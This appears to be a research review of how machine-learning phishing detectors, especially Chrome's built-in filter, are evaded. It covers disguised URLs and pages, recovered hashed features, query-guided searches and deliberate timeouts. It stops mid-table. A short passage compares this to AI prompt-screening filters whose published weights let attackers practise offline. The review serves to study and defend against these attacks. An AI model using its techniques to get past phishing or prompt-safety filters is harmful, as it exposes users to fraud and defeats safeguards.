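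General-purpose attacks on text classifiers worked poorly on addresses. Sabir and colleagues tried several on genuine addresses, and at most 5% of those addresses yielded a valid one that still imitated the brand and fooled the classifier. One attack, which replaces words with synonyms, used MySpace as a synonym for Facebook, so the resulting address might well fool a classifier but would imitate the wrong company.

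#### Training on altered addresses

The obvious response is adversarial training, or training a classifier on examples altered to fool it. In the first version of the study, Sabir and colleagues added altered addresses for the 100 popular brands to the training data. They then tested 36 retrained classifiers on altered addresses for 107 less popular shopping sites. The share of these addresses that evaded detection fell for 31 classifiers and rose for five. On average, it fell by about 6 percentage points, to 80%.

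The classifiers relied more on specific brand names than on signs of imitation. Of the three that Sabir and colleagues examined closely, two let through fewer than 5% of the fake addresses for Netflix, a frequent target, but all three let through more than 94% of those for Wish, a shopping site that phishers imitate less often. "Netflix" occurs in many phishing addresses, so the classifiers treated the word as a warning sign. They treated "login" the same way, and every classifier flagged Netflix's real login page. Retraining on more fake Netflix addresses makes classifiers rely more on such words and doesn't help them detect fake Wish addresses.

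#### What changed in the later version

The later version covers 50 classifiers and adds some that also use data about a domain's registration and hosting, such as its age. It replaces the success rate with a measure called the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses at random. If a test contains T phishing addresses that the classifier catches, M that it misses, F genuine addresses that it flags and P that it passes, then

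MCC = (T·P − F·M) / √((T + F)(T + M)(P + F)(P + M))

The classifiers' median Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell from 0.92 on ordinary addresses to 0.02 on the new test. This suggests that they had become useless, although the error rates for four of them were more mixed.

| Classifier and what it reads | Ordinary phishing missed | Altered addresses missed | Genuine brand addresses flagged |
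|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees, short strings of characters | 1% | 39% | 47% |
| Support vector machine, general shape of the address | 14% | 0% | 100% |
| Logistic regression, shape plus registration data | 8% | 2% | 41% |
| Nearest neighbours, shape plus registration data | 8% | 11% | 2% |

The classifier in the first row was the most accurate of the 50 on ordinary addresses. In the new test it missed 39% of the altered addresses and flagged nearly half of the genuine ones. The median MCC of 0.02 therefore reflects both evasion and false alarms on genuine addresses. A low miss rate does not by itself show that a classifier works, since the one in the second row flagged every address.

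The MCC also depends on the mix of addresses in the test. The published error rates imply that altered addresses outnumbered genuine ones by more than a hundred to one, which lowers the score even for a good classifier. The nearest-neighbours classifier, which compares each address with the most similar ones in its training data, scored 0.24. With the same error rates and equal numbers of altered and genuine addresses, it would score 0.87. The same correction raises the boosted trees' score only from 0.025 to 0.14. So the typical classifier did fail, but at least one that used registration data hardly got worse.

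That seems to support using signals that are hard to fake, but the test probably overstated how well they work. Sabir and colleagues used altered addresses that nobody had registered, so the addresses had no age, hosting or certificate. A real phisher would register the name first, and the record would then show a recent registration instead of being blank. Collecting the registration data also took an average of 16 seconds per address, which is far too long for a detector that delays page loading, though not for one that fills a blocklist in the background.

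### Cheap changes to working pages

Many detectors also analyze the page's code. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) altered phishing pages as well as their addresses, and considered how much effort a phisher would make. They reasoned that few phishers would spend days studying a detector, because most phishing fails even when the page gets past it. Their standard attacker knows a few of the features that detectors commonly use, which anyone can learn from published research, but never sees a detector's verdict on a page.

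Apruzzese and colleagues trained 18 detectors, one for each combination of two public collections of pages (δPhish and Zenodo), three types of classifier and three sets of features. The classifiers were logistic regression, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and a convolutional neural network. Each used 35 features of the page's address, 22 features of its code, or all 57. The researchers trained every detector 50 times on different random samples to tell real effects from chance. For each collection, they then took 100 phishing pages that the best detector had caught and made 12 altered versions of each.

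According to the paper's abstract, the realistic attacks reduced detection by 3% to 10%. In the detailed results, both figures are for random forests that used only the page's code, with the 3% drop on Zenodo and the 10% on δPhish. Other detectors did much worse. When the attacker changed both the address and the page, the logistic regression that used all the features on δPhish went from catching 86% of the pages to 36%. The random forest and the neural network fell from about 95% to about 80%.

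On Zenodo the logistic regression failed again, while the other two detectors that used all the features barely changed. The neural network's small drop was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the random forest's was not (p = 0.22). The abstract calls detectors without a significant drop immune, which is a little strong. Even if the attack did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the random forest's about 22% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the attack had no effect, although after 50 repetitions any effect was probably small.

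Some of the attacks raised the detection rate. A random forest that used only the address caught 56% of the original δPhish pages, but about 84% of them after the attacker had changed their addresses. The attacker had guessed wrongly which addresses the classifier would label harmless, and had no feedback to reveal the mistake.

### A better choice of change

In *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2022; final version 2023), the same three researchers extended this work. They tried 24 more changes to the page's code, again without access to the detector, and sorted them by how noticeable they would be to a visitor. Eleven were invisible, nine were slight and four were obvious.

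The most effective invisible change defeated detectors that had seemed fairly robust. On δPhish, the random forest that used all the features went from catching 94.5% of the pages to catching 3.7%. The one that used only the page's code, which had lost only ten points in the earlier experiment, went from 94.7% to zero. Results on Zenodo were similar. Visible changes, such as altering the colour of the text, reduced detection least, so on these two collections a phisher could fool both the detector and the visitor.

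The abstract of the extended paper still gives 3% to 10% for realistic attacks. That figure describes the first set of low-effort changes and is a poor estimate of what such changes can do in general.

The new results also have a weakness, because Yuan and colleagues report figures for the most effective change in each group, which they identified by testing them all. A phisher with the same list but no feedback might pick a change that does nothing. The experiment therefore shows that an easy, invisible change can evade these detectors, but not how often a real phisher would find it.

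### Changes made inside the detector

Much of the research on evasion skips the page and edits its features directly. *SpacePhish* is useful here because Apruzzese and colleagues attacked the same detectors in both ways. Besides the standard attacker, they considered three with more knowledge or access:

- One still alters only the page or its address, but knows exactly where the detector draws the line between a suspicious and a harmless value for the chosen features.
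- Another interferes with the program that computes the features, although the results must still be ones that a real page could have.
- The most powerful attacker overwrites the features just before the classifier reads them, and can create combinations that no page could produce.

On the δPhish dataset, every detector that relied on page code alone let every page through when the most powerful attacker overwrote the page-code features. The same detectors held up much better when the attacker had to change a real page or was limited to feature values that a real page could have. A study that tested only overwritten features would have reported total failure and overstated what a phisher with the same tricks could do.

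The neural network trained on Zenodo, however, was more robust to changes in the computed features than to changes in the page itself. For the random forest on δPhish, the two kinds of attack had similar effects. The researchers had predicted how changing a page would alter its features, and they admit that some predictions were wrong. An experiment that changes only the features may therefore overstate or understate a classifier's robustness, and researchers have to build the page to find out which.

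The later experiments also tested changes made inside the detector. Comparing the results for δPhish shows that access mattered less than which change was made.

| Change | Access to the detector | Detectors | Fall in detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cheap change to the page's code | None | Random forest, page code only | 10 points |
| Best invisible change to the page's code | None | All that read page code | 68 to 95 points |
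| One further change to the computed features | Can alter how the program computes them | All that read page code | 1 to 8 points |
| One further change to the final numbers | Can overwrite them | Page code only | 10 to 17 points |

*Multi-SpacePhish* also reports that one detection rate fell from 0.95 to 0 when an attacker changed the page and the computed features together. That attack requires breaking in, so it is less alarming than a single invisible change to the page, which cut a detector's rate from 0.947 to 0 without a break-in.

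Apruzzese and colleagues defend the attacks on computed features against Pierazzi's criticism that many of them match no real page. They argue that this doesn't matter if an attacker has taken over a device that runs the detector, because he can then write any feature values he likes. This is true, but such an attacker could usually just change the verdict from "phishing" to "legitimate". The researchers exclude that case because it has nothing to do with machine learning, which is sensible for their study, but a real intruder could still choose it. In ordinary phishing, the criminal controls only the page and its address, so the attacks on real pages are the relevant ones.

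### What query access adds

Tests on the detectors from a 2022 evasion contest show how much feedback helps an attacker. The organisers supplied ten phishing pages and eight detectors that read a page's code, and let participants see each detector's score. Yuan and colleagues first ignored the scores and applied an easy change from their earlier experiment to all ten pages. The score fell by an average of only 3.4% across all pages and detectors. For two of the detectors the average fall was 17.5%, and a few pages dropped below 0.5, the point at which the verdict changes, including one that went from 0.90 to 0.43.

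They then varied the amount and form of the change and checked the scores again. The score of the page that had reached 0.43 fell below 0.2, and a slightly different form of the change fooled a third detector. This was a query-guided attack, though they did it by hand and for only a few pages.

Their larger set of changes shows why feedback matters so much. The best invisible change lowered the scores of two of the eight detectors from almost 0.9 to 0.02, and those of two others considerably. It raised the scores of the other four by about 0.01. A different, slightly visible change lowered the scores of two of those four by about 0.2. The attacker needed different changes for different detectors, and a phisher who can't see any response doesn't know which detector he is facing.

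Experiments can produce very different success rates for the same changes and the same detector, depending on whether the attacker can test pages before sending them. Suppose an attacker has 24 possible changes and only one fools the detector. An attacker who picks one at random succeeds one time in 24, or about 4% of the time. An attacker who can test pages first finds the right change within 24 tries and then succeeds every time.

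If no single change is enough, the attacker has to combine them, and 24 changes have 2²⁴ combinations, or nearly 17 million. Scores make this search manageable. The attacker tests each change alone and keeps the one that lowers the score most, then tests the other 23 on top of it, and so on. Even if this continues until every change is in use, it takes

24 + 23 + … + 1 = 300 queries

The method can miss the best combination of changes, because two changes may work only when made together. But the attacker needs only one combination that gets past the detector.

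An attack that uses a detector's scores can still do poorly if it starts from the wrong addresses. In the first version of their study, Sabir and colleagues compared their own program, which used no scores, with DeepPhish, an earlier one that used a detector's scores to choose which existing phishing addresses to imitate. DeepPhish got 14% of its addresses past the neural networks and 26% past the older classifiers, compared with 67% to 68% for their program. DeepPhish imitated addresses that already looked like phishing, whereas their program started from genuine ones.

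Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that many phishers would search in this way. A phisher who posts a link on social media doesn't know which detector his victims use, and the detector's operator can undo his work by retraining the classifier. They also note that an earlier attack on Chrome's built-in filter took more than 24 hours of constant queries. But a day's search spread over a thousand pages takes less than a minute and a half per page, so how quickly the operator retrains may matter more than the number of queries.

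### Detectors that compare a page with a brand

Some detectors, such as Sigma's, compare the look of a page, or the logo on it, with pictures from well-known brands. If the page looks like a bank's but has a different address, it is probably phishing. Misspelled addresses and invisible changes to the code don't help attackers much against these detectors.

The main weakness of these detectors is their limited list of brands. According to Sabir and colleagues, three leading research systems of this kind covered 155, 188 and 277 brands. A phisher who imitates a local credit union doesn't have to disguise anything, because the detector has no picture to compare the page with. These systems can also flag an honest business that puts Instagram's logo on its page. Sabir and colleagues describe most of the systems as sensitive to rotation and layout.

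Neither SpacePhish experiment included detectors of this type. Apruzzese and colleagues expect attacks on them to resemble the attacks that work well against image classifiers in the laboratory. The comparison is reasonable, but the phisher's altered page must also look right to someone who knows the brand.

### Defences under test

A defence that does well against past attacks may fail as soon as attackers learn about it, so a test is much more informative if the attacker knows about the defence and can adapt to it. Few tests of phishing detectors include such an attacker.

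Sabir and colleagues tested adversarial training again in the later version of their study. After retraining, the older types of classifier missed fewer altered addresses for new brands but flagged more genuine addresses. The neural networks missed about as many altered addresses as before and flagged more genuine ones. Only the classifiers that used registration data made fewer errors of both kinds, and the same caveat about unregistered names applies to them.

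They also combined several of their more robust classifiers into one. The combination made no errors in cross-validation, where the test addresses came from the same data as the training addresses. It missed 32% of altered addresses for popular brands and flagged 20% of the genuine ones. It missed 92% of altered addresses for brands missing from the training data, so the perfect cross-validation score was almost useless for predicting how it would perform on new brands.

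The program in these tests generated its addresses the same way whichever defence the detector used, so the results are closer to a best case for the defender. An attacker who knew that the operator had retrained the detector on popular brands could switch to less popular ones, and the figure of 92% suggests that this would usually work.

*SpacePhish* tests a simpler defence, leaving out the features that the attacker is likely to change. A detector that reads only the page's code can't be fooled by a new address, and in the experiments these detectors caught exactly as many phishing pages as before when the attacker changed only the address. The loss of accuracy from leaving out features depended on the dataset. On Zenodo, the random forest that read only page code caught 5% fewer phishing pages than the one with all the features and wrongly flagged 2% more of the harmless ones. If that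 2% means two percentage points, it adds 20,000 false warnings for every million harmless pages. On δPhish, using only the address halved the random forest's detection rate even without an attack.

Apruzzese and colleagues assumed an attacker who expects the detector to use all the features, so the attacker didn't know about this defence either. In their follow-up, the attacker targeted the features that were left. The random forest that read only page code, and so couldn't be fooled by a change of address, fell from 94.7% to zero.

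Other defences come with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the detector's verdict. Apruzzese and colleagues object that real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. Large changes to a photograph are noticeable, but a phisher can add a lot of code to a page without the visitor seeing any of it. A guarantee about small changes would help only if size were measured by the effort the change takes the phisher.

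A phisher can also copy the feature values of harmless pages. *Building Robust Phishing Detection System* (Lee, Ye and colleagues, 2020) starts from this threat. No classifier can catch a perfect copy, so the defender has to make copying difficult, for example by hiding which features the classifier uses.

*Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (Apruzzese and Subrahmanian, 2022) describes attackers who have different amounts of partial knowledge about a detector, and shows that their attacks severely reduce its effectiveness. The paper proposes a defence, the Protective Operation Chain, which transforms the features in ways the attacker doesn't know. An attacker who has learned from published research that a certain feature matters can still change it, but can no longer predict how this will affect the verdict.

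The protection is therefore strongest against the attacker in the first SpacePhish experiment, who knows some of the features and never sees a verdict. It should be weaker against an attacker with query access, because a phisher who can submit several versions of a page and see which one passes doesn't need to know the features.

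## Tests of the phishing filter built into Chrome

Most of the detectors in the laboratory experiments existed only for research, but Chrome's filter runs on the computers of about three billion people. Because it comes with the browser, anyone can reverse-engineer a copy. Researchers published tests of it in 2016, 2020, 2023 and 2024. The first three teams disguised phishing pages to get them past the filter. The last team mainly tested ordinary, undisguised phishing pages and found that the filter missed most of them.

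### How the filter works

Chrome compares an address with the blocklist first. If there is no match, a scoring model inside the browser examines the page. Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, extracted this model from Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and worked out its arithmetic. The model had 2,130 rules, each with a weight w:

L = w₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + … + w₂₁₃₀V₂₁₃₀

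The model converted the sum L to a score between 0 and 1 using the same formula as Google's server-side classifier. The first rule was a constant. Every other rule combined one to four features of the page, and V was the product of their values, which lay between 0 and 1. A rule with two features therefore had no effect unless both were present. One such rule had a weight of −1.27, so having both features lowered a page's phishing score.

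If the score reached 0.5, Chrome sent the page's address to Google's servers and blocked the page only if they confirmed that it was phishing. If the score was lower, Chrome showed the page without contacting the servers. A phisher who could keep the browser's score below 0.5 therefore also avoided Google's stronger server-side checks, at least until a user reported the page or the link appeared in Gmail's spam.

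Google later added a second model that classifies pages by their appearance. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) explains that the browser takes a screenshot, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels and passes it to a small neural network. The network produces 19 scores, one for harmless pages and 18 that probably correspond to frequently imitated brands such as Netflix and Microsoft. A page counts as suspicious if any of the 18 exceeds its threshold.

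Both models have to be small and fast. In *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024) found that Chrome gives up if computing a page's features takes more than half a second, and that the models use only information already on the user's computer. According to Whittaker and colleagues, Google's server-side classifier also uses the page's hosting, its standing in Google's search ranking and the share of its domain's email that is not spam. These signals are hard to fake, but they are not available to the models in the browser.

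### Recovering the rules

Google had tried to hide the scoring model's features by storing them as hashes. A hash can't be reversed, but anyone can guess a likely word, compute its hash and see whether it matches a stored one. Liang and colleagues recovered 815 of the 1,009 features this way in about a day of computing. That gave them 84.8% of the rules in full and another 9.2% in part.

They then took 100 recent phishing pages and disguised each one in two ways, by adding features that looked innocent and by removing features that looked suspicious. Either disguise got all 100 pages past the filter in the current version of Chrome. When the researchers added features, they needed an average of two to four per page, depending on the type.

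An imitation of Chase Bank's login page scored 0.9986, which corresponds to a sum L of about 6.6. Six added terms were enough to reduce the score to 0.2784, or an L of about −1.0. Each term therefore lowered L by about 1.3 on average, and the visitor didn't have to see any of them.

Whittaker and colleagues predicted that attacks on the server-side classifier would be limited or expensive. Liang and colleagues argue that this doesn't hold for the model in the browser, where a phisher can see from the model which changes will work and choose ones that are easy to hide. Their experiment leaves the original prediction largely untested, since the disguised pages never reached the server-side classifier.

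Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, object that some of the 2016 disguises visibly damaged the page. They wrote a program that alters a page's code step by step without changing its appearance, and screenshots from before and after were identical pixel for pixel. They tested it on 305 pages that the filter had caught, assuming three levels of attacker knowledge about the filter. All 305 pages evaded the filter at every level, with an average computing time of less than a second per page.

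The team also tested some of the altered pages on TrafficLight, a browser add-on from the security company Bitdefender whose design is secret. TrafficLight had caught only 32 of the 305 original pages, so the team used the altered versions of those 32.

| What the attacker knew about Chrome's filter | Average number of features changed | Passed Chrome | Passed TrafficLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and weights | 1.3 | 305 of 305 | 0 of 32 |
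| Rules only | 6.0 | 305 of 305 | 16 of 32 |
| Only each page's score | 5.0 | 305 of 305 | 26 of 32 |

(The 5.0 leaves out seven stubborn pages, which took between 543 and 1,032 additions each.)

The attacker who knew most about Chrome did worst against TrafficLight. Lei and colleagues think this is because a fully informed attacker makes a few changes aimed at Chrome's rules, while an attacker who sees only scores makes broader changes that also confuse other detectors. In the best result, 26 of 32 pages (81%) evaded TrafficLight. With so few pages, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 91%. The attacker never queried TrafficLight while making these pages.

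Lei and colleagues also propose a defence called Pelican, which compares the structure of a new page with that of phishing pages caught recently. It recognised all 915 altered pages, three made from each original. However, they compared each altered page with its own original, which assumes that the filter had already caught the undisguised version. They also did not design the attacks to evade Pelican, and they acknowledge that it is weak against a phisher who builds a disguised page from scratch.

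### Disguising the screenshot

The image model stopped one kind of evasion, because changes that don't affect a page's appearance can't affect a screenshot. But when Miao and colleagues slightly altered the appearance of 135 real phishing pages that the model had caught, all 135 passed. Preparing a page took an average of 10.7 minutes on a laptop, and a phisher can reuse the result for every victim.

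The weakness published in 2016 also still worked on the scoring model seven years later. Miao and colleagues needed it for only 20 of their 135 pages, because the scoring model didn't flag the other 115. Detecting most of these pages therefore depended on the image model, which was newer and supposedly stronger.

The test used a slightly modified copy of Chromium, because the browser normally skips pages stored on the user's own machine. The change is unlikely to have affected the models' verdicts.

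Changing a page's appearance to evade the filter could make visitors suspicious. To test this, the team showed 23 computer science students altered and original pages for five seconds each and asked them to point out anything abnormal. The students correctly located a change in 34% of the altered pages, but they also reported changes in 33% of the original ones. They had been told to look for oddities, which a person hurrying to log in would not be doing.

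Two simple defences caught most of the altered pages again:

- Miao and colleagues retrained the image model on 50 of the altered pages, and it caught all 85 of the others.
- They also smoothed each screenshot before the model judged it, which removes small irregularities. The original model then caught 92 of the 135 pages, or 68%.

Both figures apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, and the researchers expect attackers to adapt. The researchers give no false positive rate for either defence. A model that flagged every page would catch all 85 too, so the result doesn't show that Google could deploy the retrained model. It does suggest that the image model failed partly because its training data lacked pages of this kind.

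### Pages that needed no disguise

Lei and colleagues started their 2020 study with 3,000 phishing sites. Chrome's scoring model flagged only 305, which became the pages used in the study, and the other 2,695 passed without modification. Deliberate evasion raised the share of pages that got through from 90% to 100%, so most of the filter's failures did not depend on attackers studying it.

Pourmohamad and colleagues looked at this plain weakness over three years, in versions of Chrome from 2019 to 2023. In May 2020 they visited 300 known phishing pages. The browser scored only 66% of them. For the rest, the check failed before it produced a score, often because the model had not loaded. Of the pages that did get a score, the model identified 14% as phishing. Together these figures give

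0.66 × 0.14 ≈ 0.09

so the browser recognised about 9% of the pages. Since the servers were asked only about pages that the browser found suspicious, even a perfect classifier on the servers could not have raised that share.

The paper is inconsistent about the 14% figure, giving it for both May 2020 and the last version tested, while a chart shows the model missing 96% of pages in May 2020. Whichever figure is right, the scoring model missed at least 86% of the phishing pages it examined, which fits the 90% miss rate that Lei and colleagues found on a much larger sample.

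About a tenth of the failures before scoring happened because computing the features took longer than the half second allowed. Pourmohamad and colleagues confirmed that an attacker can cause this timeout deliberately. A better model would not prevent this, because the timeout happens before the model runs.

#### From one browser to the blocklist

When one user's Chrome browser recognises a phishing page, Google should add the page to the blocklist that protects all Chrome, Firefox and Safari users. To test this, Pourmohamad and colleagues put harmless imitations of phishing pages on new web addresses, visited them with Chrome and recorded whether Google blocklisted them within seven days.

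In May 2020 the researchers reported some of the pages directly to Google and left the others for the browser to detect. On desktop Chrome, Google blocklisted 310 of the 315 reported pages but only one of the 175 unreported ones. Google's server-side checks therefore worked well on reported addresses, but the model in the browser contributed almost nothing.

The researchers told Google about these problems in February 2021. The Chrome team agreed with the findings and said it was working on improvements. A test in July 2021 found the same problems. Results were clearly better in a test in April 2023, after Google had added the image model. The researchers reported none of the pages in that test.

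| Test pages, April 2023 | Protection level | Blocklisted within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Login page, random address | Standard | 18 of 35 |
| Login page, address resembling a brand | Standard | 16 of 35 |
| Login page, random address | Enhanced | 23 of 35 |
| Cloaked login page, random address | Standard | 1 of 35 |
| Cloaked login page, address resembling a brand | Enhanced | 3 of 35 |
| Page that shows no login form at first | Standard or Enhanced | 0 of 70 |

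The paper's headline figure of 51% comes from the first row. Speed was a bigger problem than coverage. Google blocklisted none of the uncloaked login pages in the first half hour and only 10% within an hour, which is slow for campaigns that often last less than a day. In a real campaign, many people open the page, so Chrome has more chances to report it than it had in this test. Enhanced Protection, an optional setting that sends more data to Google, did better by five pages out of 35, which could easily be chance.

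The last row probably reflects a weakness in the models. The pages asked visitors to scan a code or take some other step before logging in, and the models seem to have learned to detect login forms. A phisher could find this gap by accident, without knowing anything about the filter.

Cloaking is deliberate, but it doesn't evade the classifier in the browser, which analyzes the same page the victim sees. Cloaking may contribute to the poor results if Google's servers visit a suspicious page themselves before blocklisting it and receive the innocent version. The results must have other causes too, because in 2020 Google blocklisted 173 of 175 cloaked pages on desktop Chrome after the researchers reported them.

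Researchers have published better models, but few would work in a browser. Pourmohamad and colleagues reviewed 25 papers from the previous five years and judged most of the methods unsuitable because they were too slow, too complex, too specialised or dependent on outside data. One method took about three seconds to classify a malicious page, six times Chrome's limit.

### What Google changed in 2025 and 2026

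Google has since added language models to the filter, mainly for people who turn on Enhanced Protection. In 2025 it began using Gemini Nano, a model small enough to run on the user's computer, as Google announced in *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams*. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Chrome runs the model only when a page shows certain signs of a tech support scam, which offers to fix a made-up computer problem. One sign is use of the keyboard lock, which lets a page take over certain keys. The model reads the page and summarises what it seems to be for, and Google's servers use the summary to decide whether the page is a scam. Google says it receives these summaries only from users with Enhanced Protection, though everyone benefits once it adds a newly discovered scam page to the blocklist.

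This design has the same weakness as the old one. A page that shows none of the expected signs never reaches the language model, so the model's quality matters only for pages that a much simpler check has already picked out.

In October 2026 Google moved more of Chrome's phishing detection to its own servers, where a Gemini model now checks pages, Rijo (2026) reports in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*. For these checks, Chrome can send Google the pages a user visits and the contents of the clipboard, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*. This is a considerable loss of privacy, but it could help against cloaking. If the browser sends the page as the user sees it, a phisher can't hide that page by showing Google's crawler a different one.

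*Google Chrome's new early warning system could help you spot scam sites* (Mangalam, 2026) describes a second, milder warning in Chrome, which can appear before Google is confident enough to call a site dangerous. A phisher used to succeed by keeping a page just below the threshold for blocking. To avoid both warnings, the page now has to look considerably more innocent. The milder warning also hurts legitimate sites with scores in the same range, and users may stop reading it if they see it too often.

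Google says that Enhanced Protection makes users ten times safer than the standard setting does (Li, 2026, *Google says Chrome's Safe Browsing Enhanced Protection mode makes users 10x safer*). In 2025 the company said it made them twice as safe. Hesse (2026) points out in *Google Chrome verbessert Schutz vor Phishing und Online-Betrug* that the new figure compares the average number of warnings users see, not the number of attacks prevented. More warnings could mean that the filter catches more phishing, that it raises more false alarms, or that its users visit riskier sites.

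Some gaps probably remain. Pourmohamad and colleagues found that the models in the browser skipped every tab in Incognito mode, and in November 2026 Diaz reported in *Security in Incognito Mode might get better* that Google was still preparing better protection there. About a billion people have Enhanced Protection, so if Chrome still has around three billion users, most of them don't get the new checks directly. All four studies predate the language models, so their detection rates are a poor guide to how well Chrome works now. Their findings about running a filter on an attacker's computer are less likely to become outdated.

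### Secrecy as a defence

Google hashed the scoring model's features to keep them secret, but researchers broke that secrecy in about a day. Liang and colleagues considered ways to strengthen it. Google could use longer phrases as features, which are harder to guess blindly, but an attacker could collect likely phrases from real web pages. Google could also withhold or scramble the source code. This would slow attackers down, but the filter would still run on a machine they control, where they can watch what it does. Liang and colleagues concluded that protecting such a classifier was an open problem.

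Frequent updates don't help much either. By late 2020 Google was sending new models and thresholds to browsers without waiting for a new version of Chrome. These updates make old knowledge of the weights less useful, but the attacker in the 2020 study who saw only scores didn't need the weights and could disguise a page again in under a second.

The main advantage of running a filter on a server is that the operator can record attempts to evade it and ban the accounts responsible. Lei and colleagues made Chrome's scoring model harder to evade by switching off at least 150 redundant rules, which changed no verdicts on 15,000 legitimate sites. For a set of difficult pages with scores above 0.9, the average number of changes an attacker needed rose from 1,332 to 3,015. This increase hardly matters when attackers can test pages on their own computers, where making 1,032 additions to one page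 took only 0.3 seconds. But if a service banned each account after ten flagged attempts, an attacker who made 3,015 flagged attempts would use up about 300 accounts, and the operator would have a record of every attempt.

A server can also use signals that a browser doesn't have, and its operator can fix a weakness for all users at once. These advantages don't require the filter's design to stay secret. Whittaker and colleagues published a detailed description of Google's server-side classifier in 2010 and still expected attacks on it to be difficult, because its search ranking and hosting signals are hard to manipulate even for someone who knows they are used.

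Some companies publish the complete weights of the filters that screen prompts to AI systems, which puts an attacker in the same position as someone with a copy of Chrome. Anthropic runs its filters only on its own servers, but this gives incomplete protection if a similar filter can be downloaded. The attacker whose pages fooled Bitdefender's TrafficLight had practised only on Chrome, so Bitdefender would have had no failed attempts to notice.

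## What real phishers do and whom they fool

Researchers made the disguised pages that fooled Chrome's filter and the laboratory detectors. Criminals could make such pages too, but they also have to convince a victim, and they have other ways to get past a filter. Studies of phishing that evaded commercial defences suggest that most phishers use simple tricks, and that many hide the page from the classifier instead of trying to fool it.

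### Nine thousand uncertain verdicts

Many of the strongest laboratory attacks compute a gradient, which measures how much a classifier's score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Attackers can use it to find the changes that lower the score fastest. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, and found no real incident that involved such an attack.

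The researchers then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector compares the look of a page with that of well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and the researchers blame most of the failures on "natural" changes that the developers could not have predicted. The phishers who made those changes may not have been trying to deceive the detector.

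The researchers examined a small part of the remainder more closely and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. Some had blurred or stretched logos, and others had a company name in the wrong style or a pattern in the background. Phishers have used such tricks for decades, and the tricks require no knowledge of the classifier.

### Testing the title's claim

The company sent the 9,000 pages to analysts because its detector could not decide about them, though later papers describe them as misses. A page that scored low enough to pass as harmless would not have been among them. A gradient attack aims to lower a page's score that far, so the sample leaves out any pages on which such an attack worked best. It could still include pages that a phisher stopped altering as soon as the detector no longer blocked them outright.

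The number of pages examined also limits the conclusion. Suppose that a share p of all the pages came from gradient attacks. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If p is 3%, a random sample of 100 pages has about a 5% chance of being clean, so a clean sample can't rule out a share of up to about 3%, or 270 of the 9,000 pages. The true share could be even higher, because the 100 pages were not chosen at random.

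The hardest problem is recognising a gradient attack, because a screenshot shows what a page looks like but not how the phisher arrived at it. A blurred logo might come from careless copying, a lucky guess or testing different versions against the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues call the missing evidence a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to provide, and ask for research on forensic methods.

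The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the title's. Simple changes can get phishing pages past a commercial detector, and nobody has shown that a criminal used gradients to do it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites the work only for the lack of concrete evidence that real attackers use gradients.

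Criminals might also search for a disguise without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes, keeps the best one and repeats the process. In the 2020 study of Chrome, the attackers who saw only each page's score got every page through. So even if phishers don't compute gradients, they may still test their pages.

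There are economic reasons to think that few phishers bother with elaborate methods. According to a comment that Apruzzese and colleagues quote on their conference poster, optimising one attack costs a criminal much less than building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common.

Some systems also give attackers little information. Facebook's spam detector, another case in the same paper, has four layers, and the first ones are meant to stop mass attempts such as repeated queries. The detector doesn't respond instantly, so a spammer may not learn which action caused the response.

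### The review queue and retraining

Sigma, the company that supplied pages to Draganovic and colleagues, uses the verdicts from its analysts' queue to build better detectors. This is a form of active learning, in which people label the cases that are hardest for a model. A label adds little when the model already identifies a phishing page correctly and with high confidence. Sigma also wants to compare new pages with confirmed phishing pages, so that a repeat triggers an immediate response.

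At five minutes a page, reviewing 9,000 pages a month would take 750 hours, or about five full-time jobs. The company could shorten the queue by narrowing the range of scores it treats as uncertain, but it would then block more legitimate pages or let more phishing through without review.

Active learning of this kind can't correct mistakes the detector makes with confidence. A phishing page with a low score never reaches an analyst, so nobody labels it unless a user reports it or another defence catches it. Without that label, the next version of the detector may make the same mistake.

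When a page does reach the queue, the analysts' verdict may come too late for the first victims, but it can still help against the next campaign. Many phishers set up their sites with ready-made packages called kits. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, cite an analysis of 20,871 kits in which 90% shared at least 90% of their code with others. One labelled page can therefore be useful against many later ones.

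### Why visual detectors miss real pages

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied detection failures on a much larger scale in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They tested six published detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages they had collected from July 2021 to July 2023. They tested a seventh on only 4,190 pages because it was so slow and expensive to run.

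A detector called Phishpedia caught 88% of the phishing pages that imitated brands on its list and 70% of all the phishing pages, but it wrongly flagged 16% of 2,500 harmless pages. PhishIntention, which also checks whether a page asks for a password, flagged none of the harmless pages but caught only 66% of the phishing pages for listed brands and 53% overall. The harmless pages were monthly copies of only 100 popular sites, so the lack of false positives is weak evidence that PhishIntention would meet the 0.1% false positive rate that Google's engineers needed.

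The researchers then examined 1,000 failures from each of the six detectors by hand. The table gives the results for three detectors that rely on logos.

| What the missed page looked like | PhishIntention | Phishpedia | Involution |
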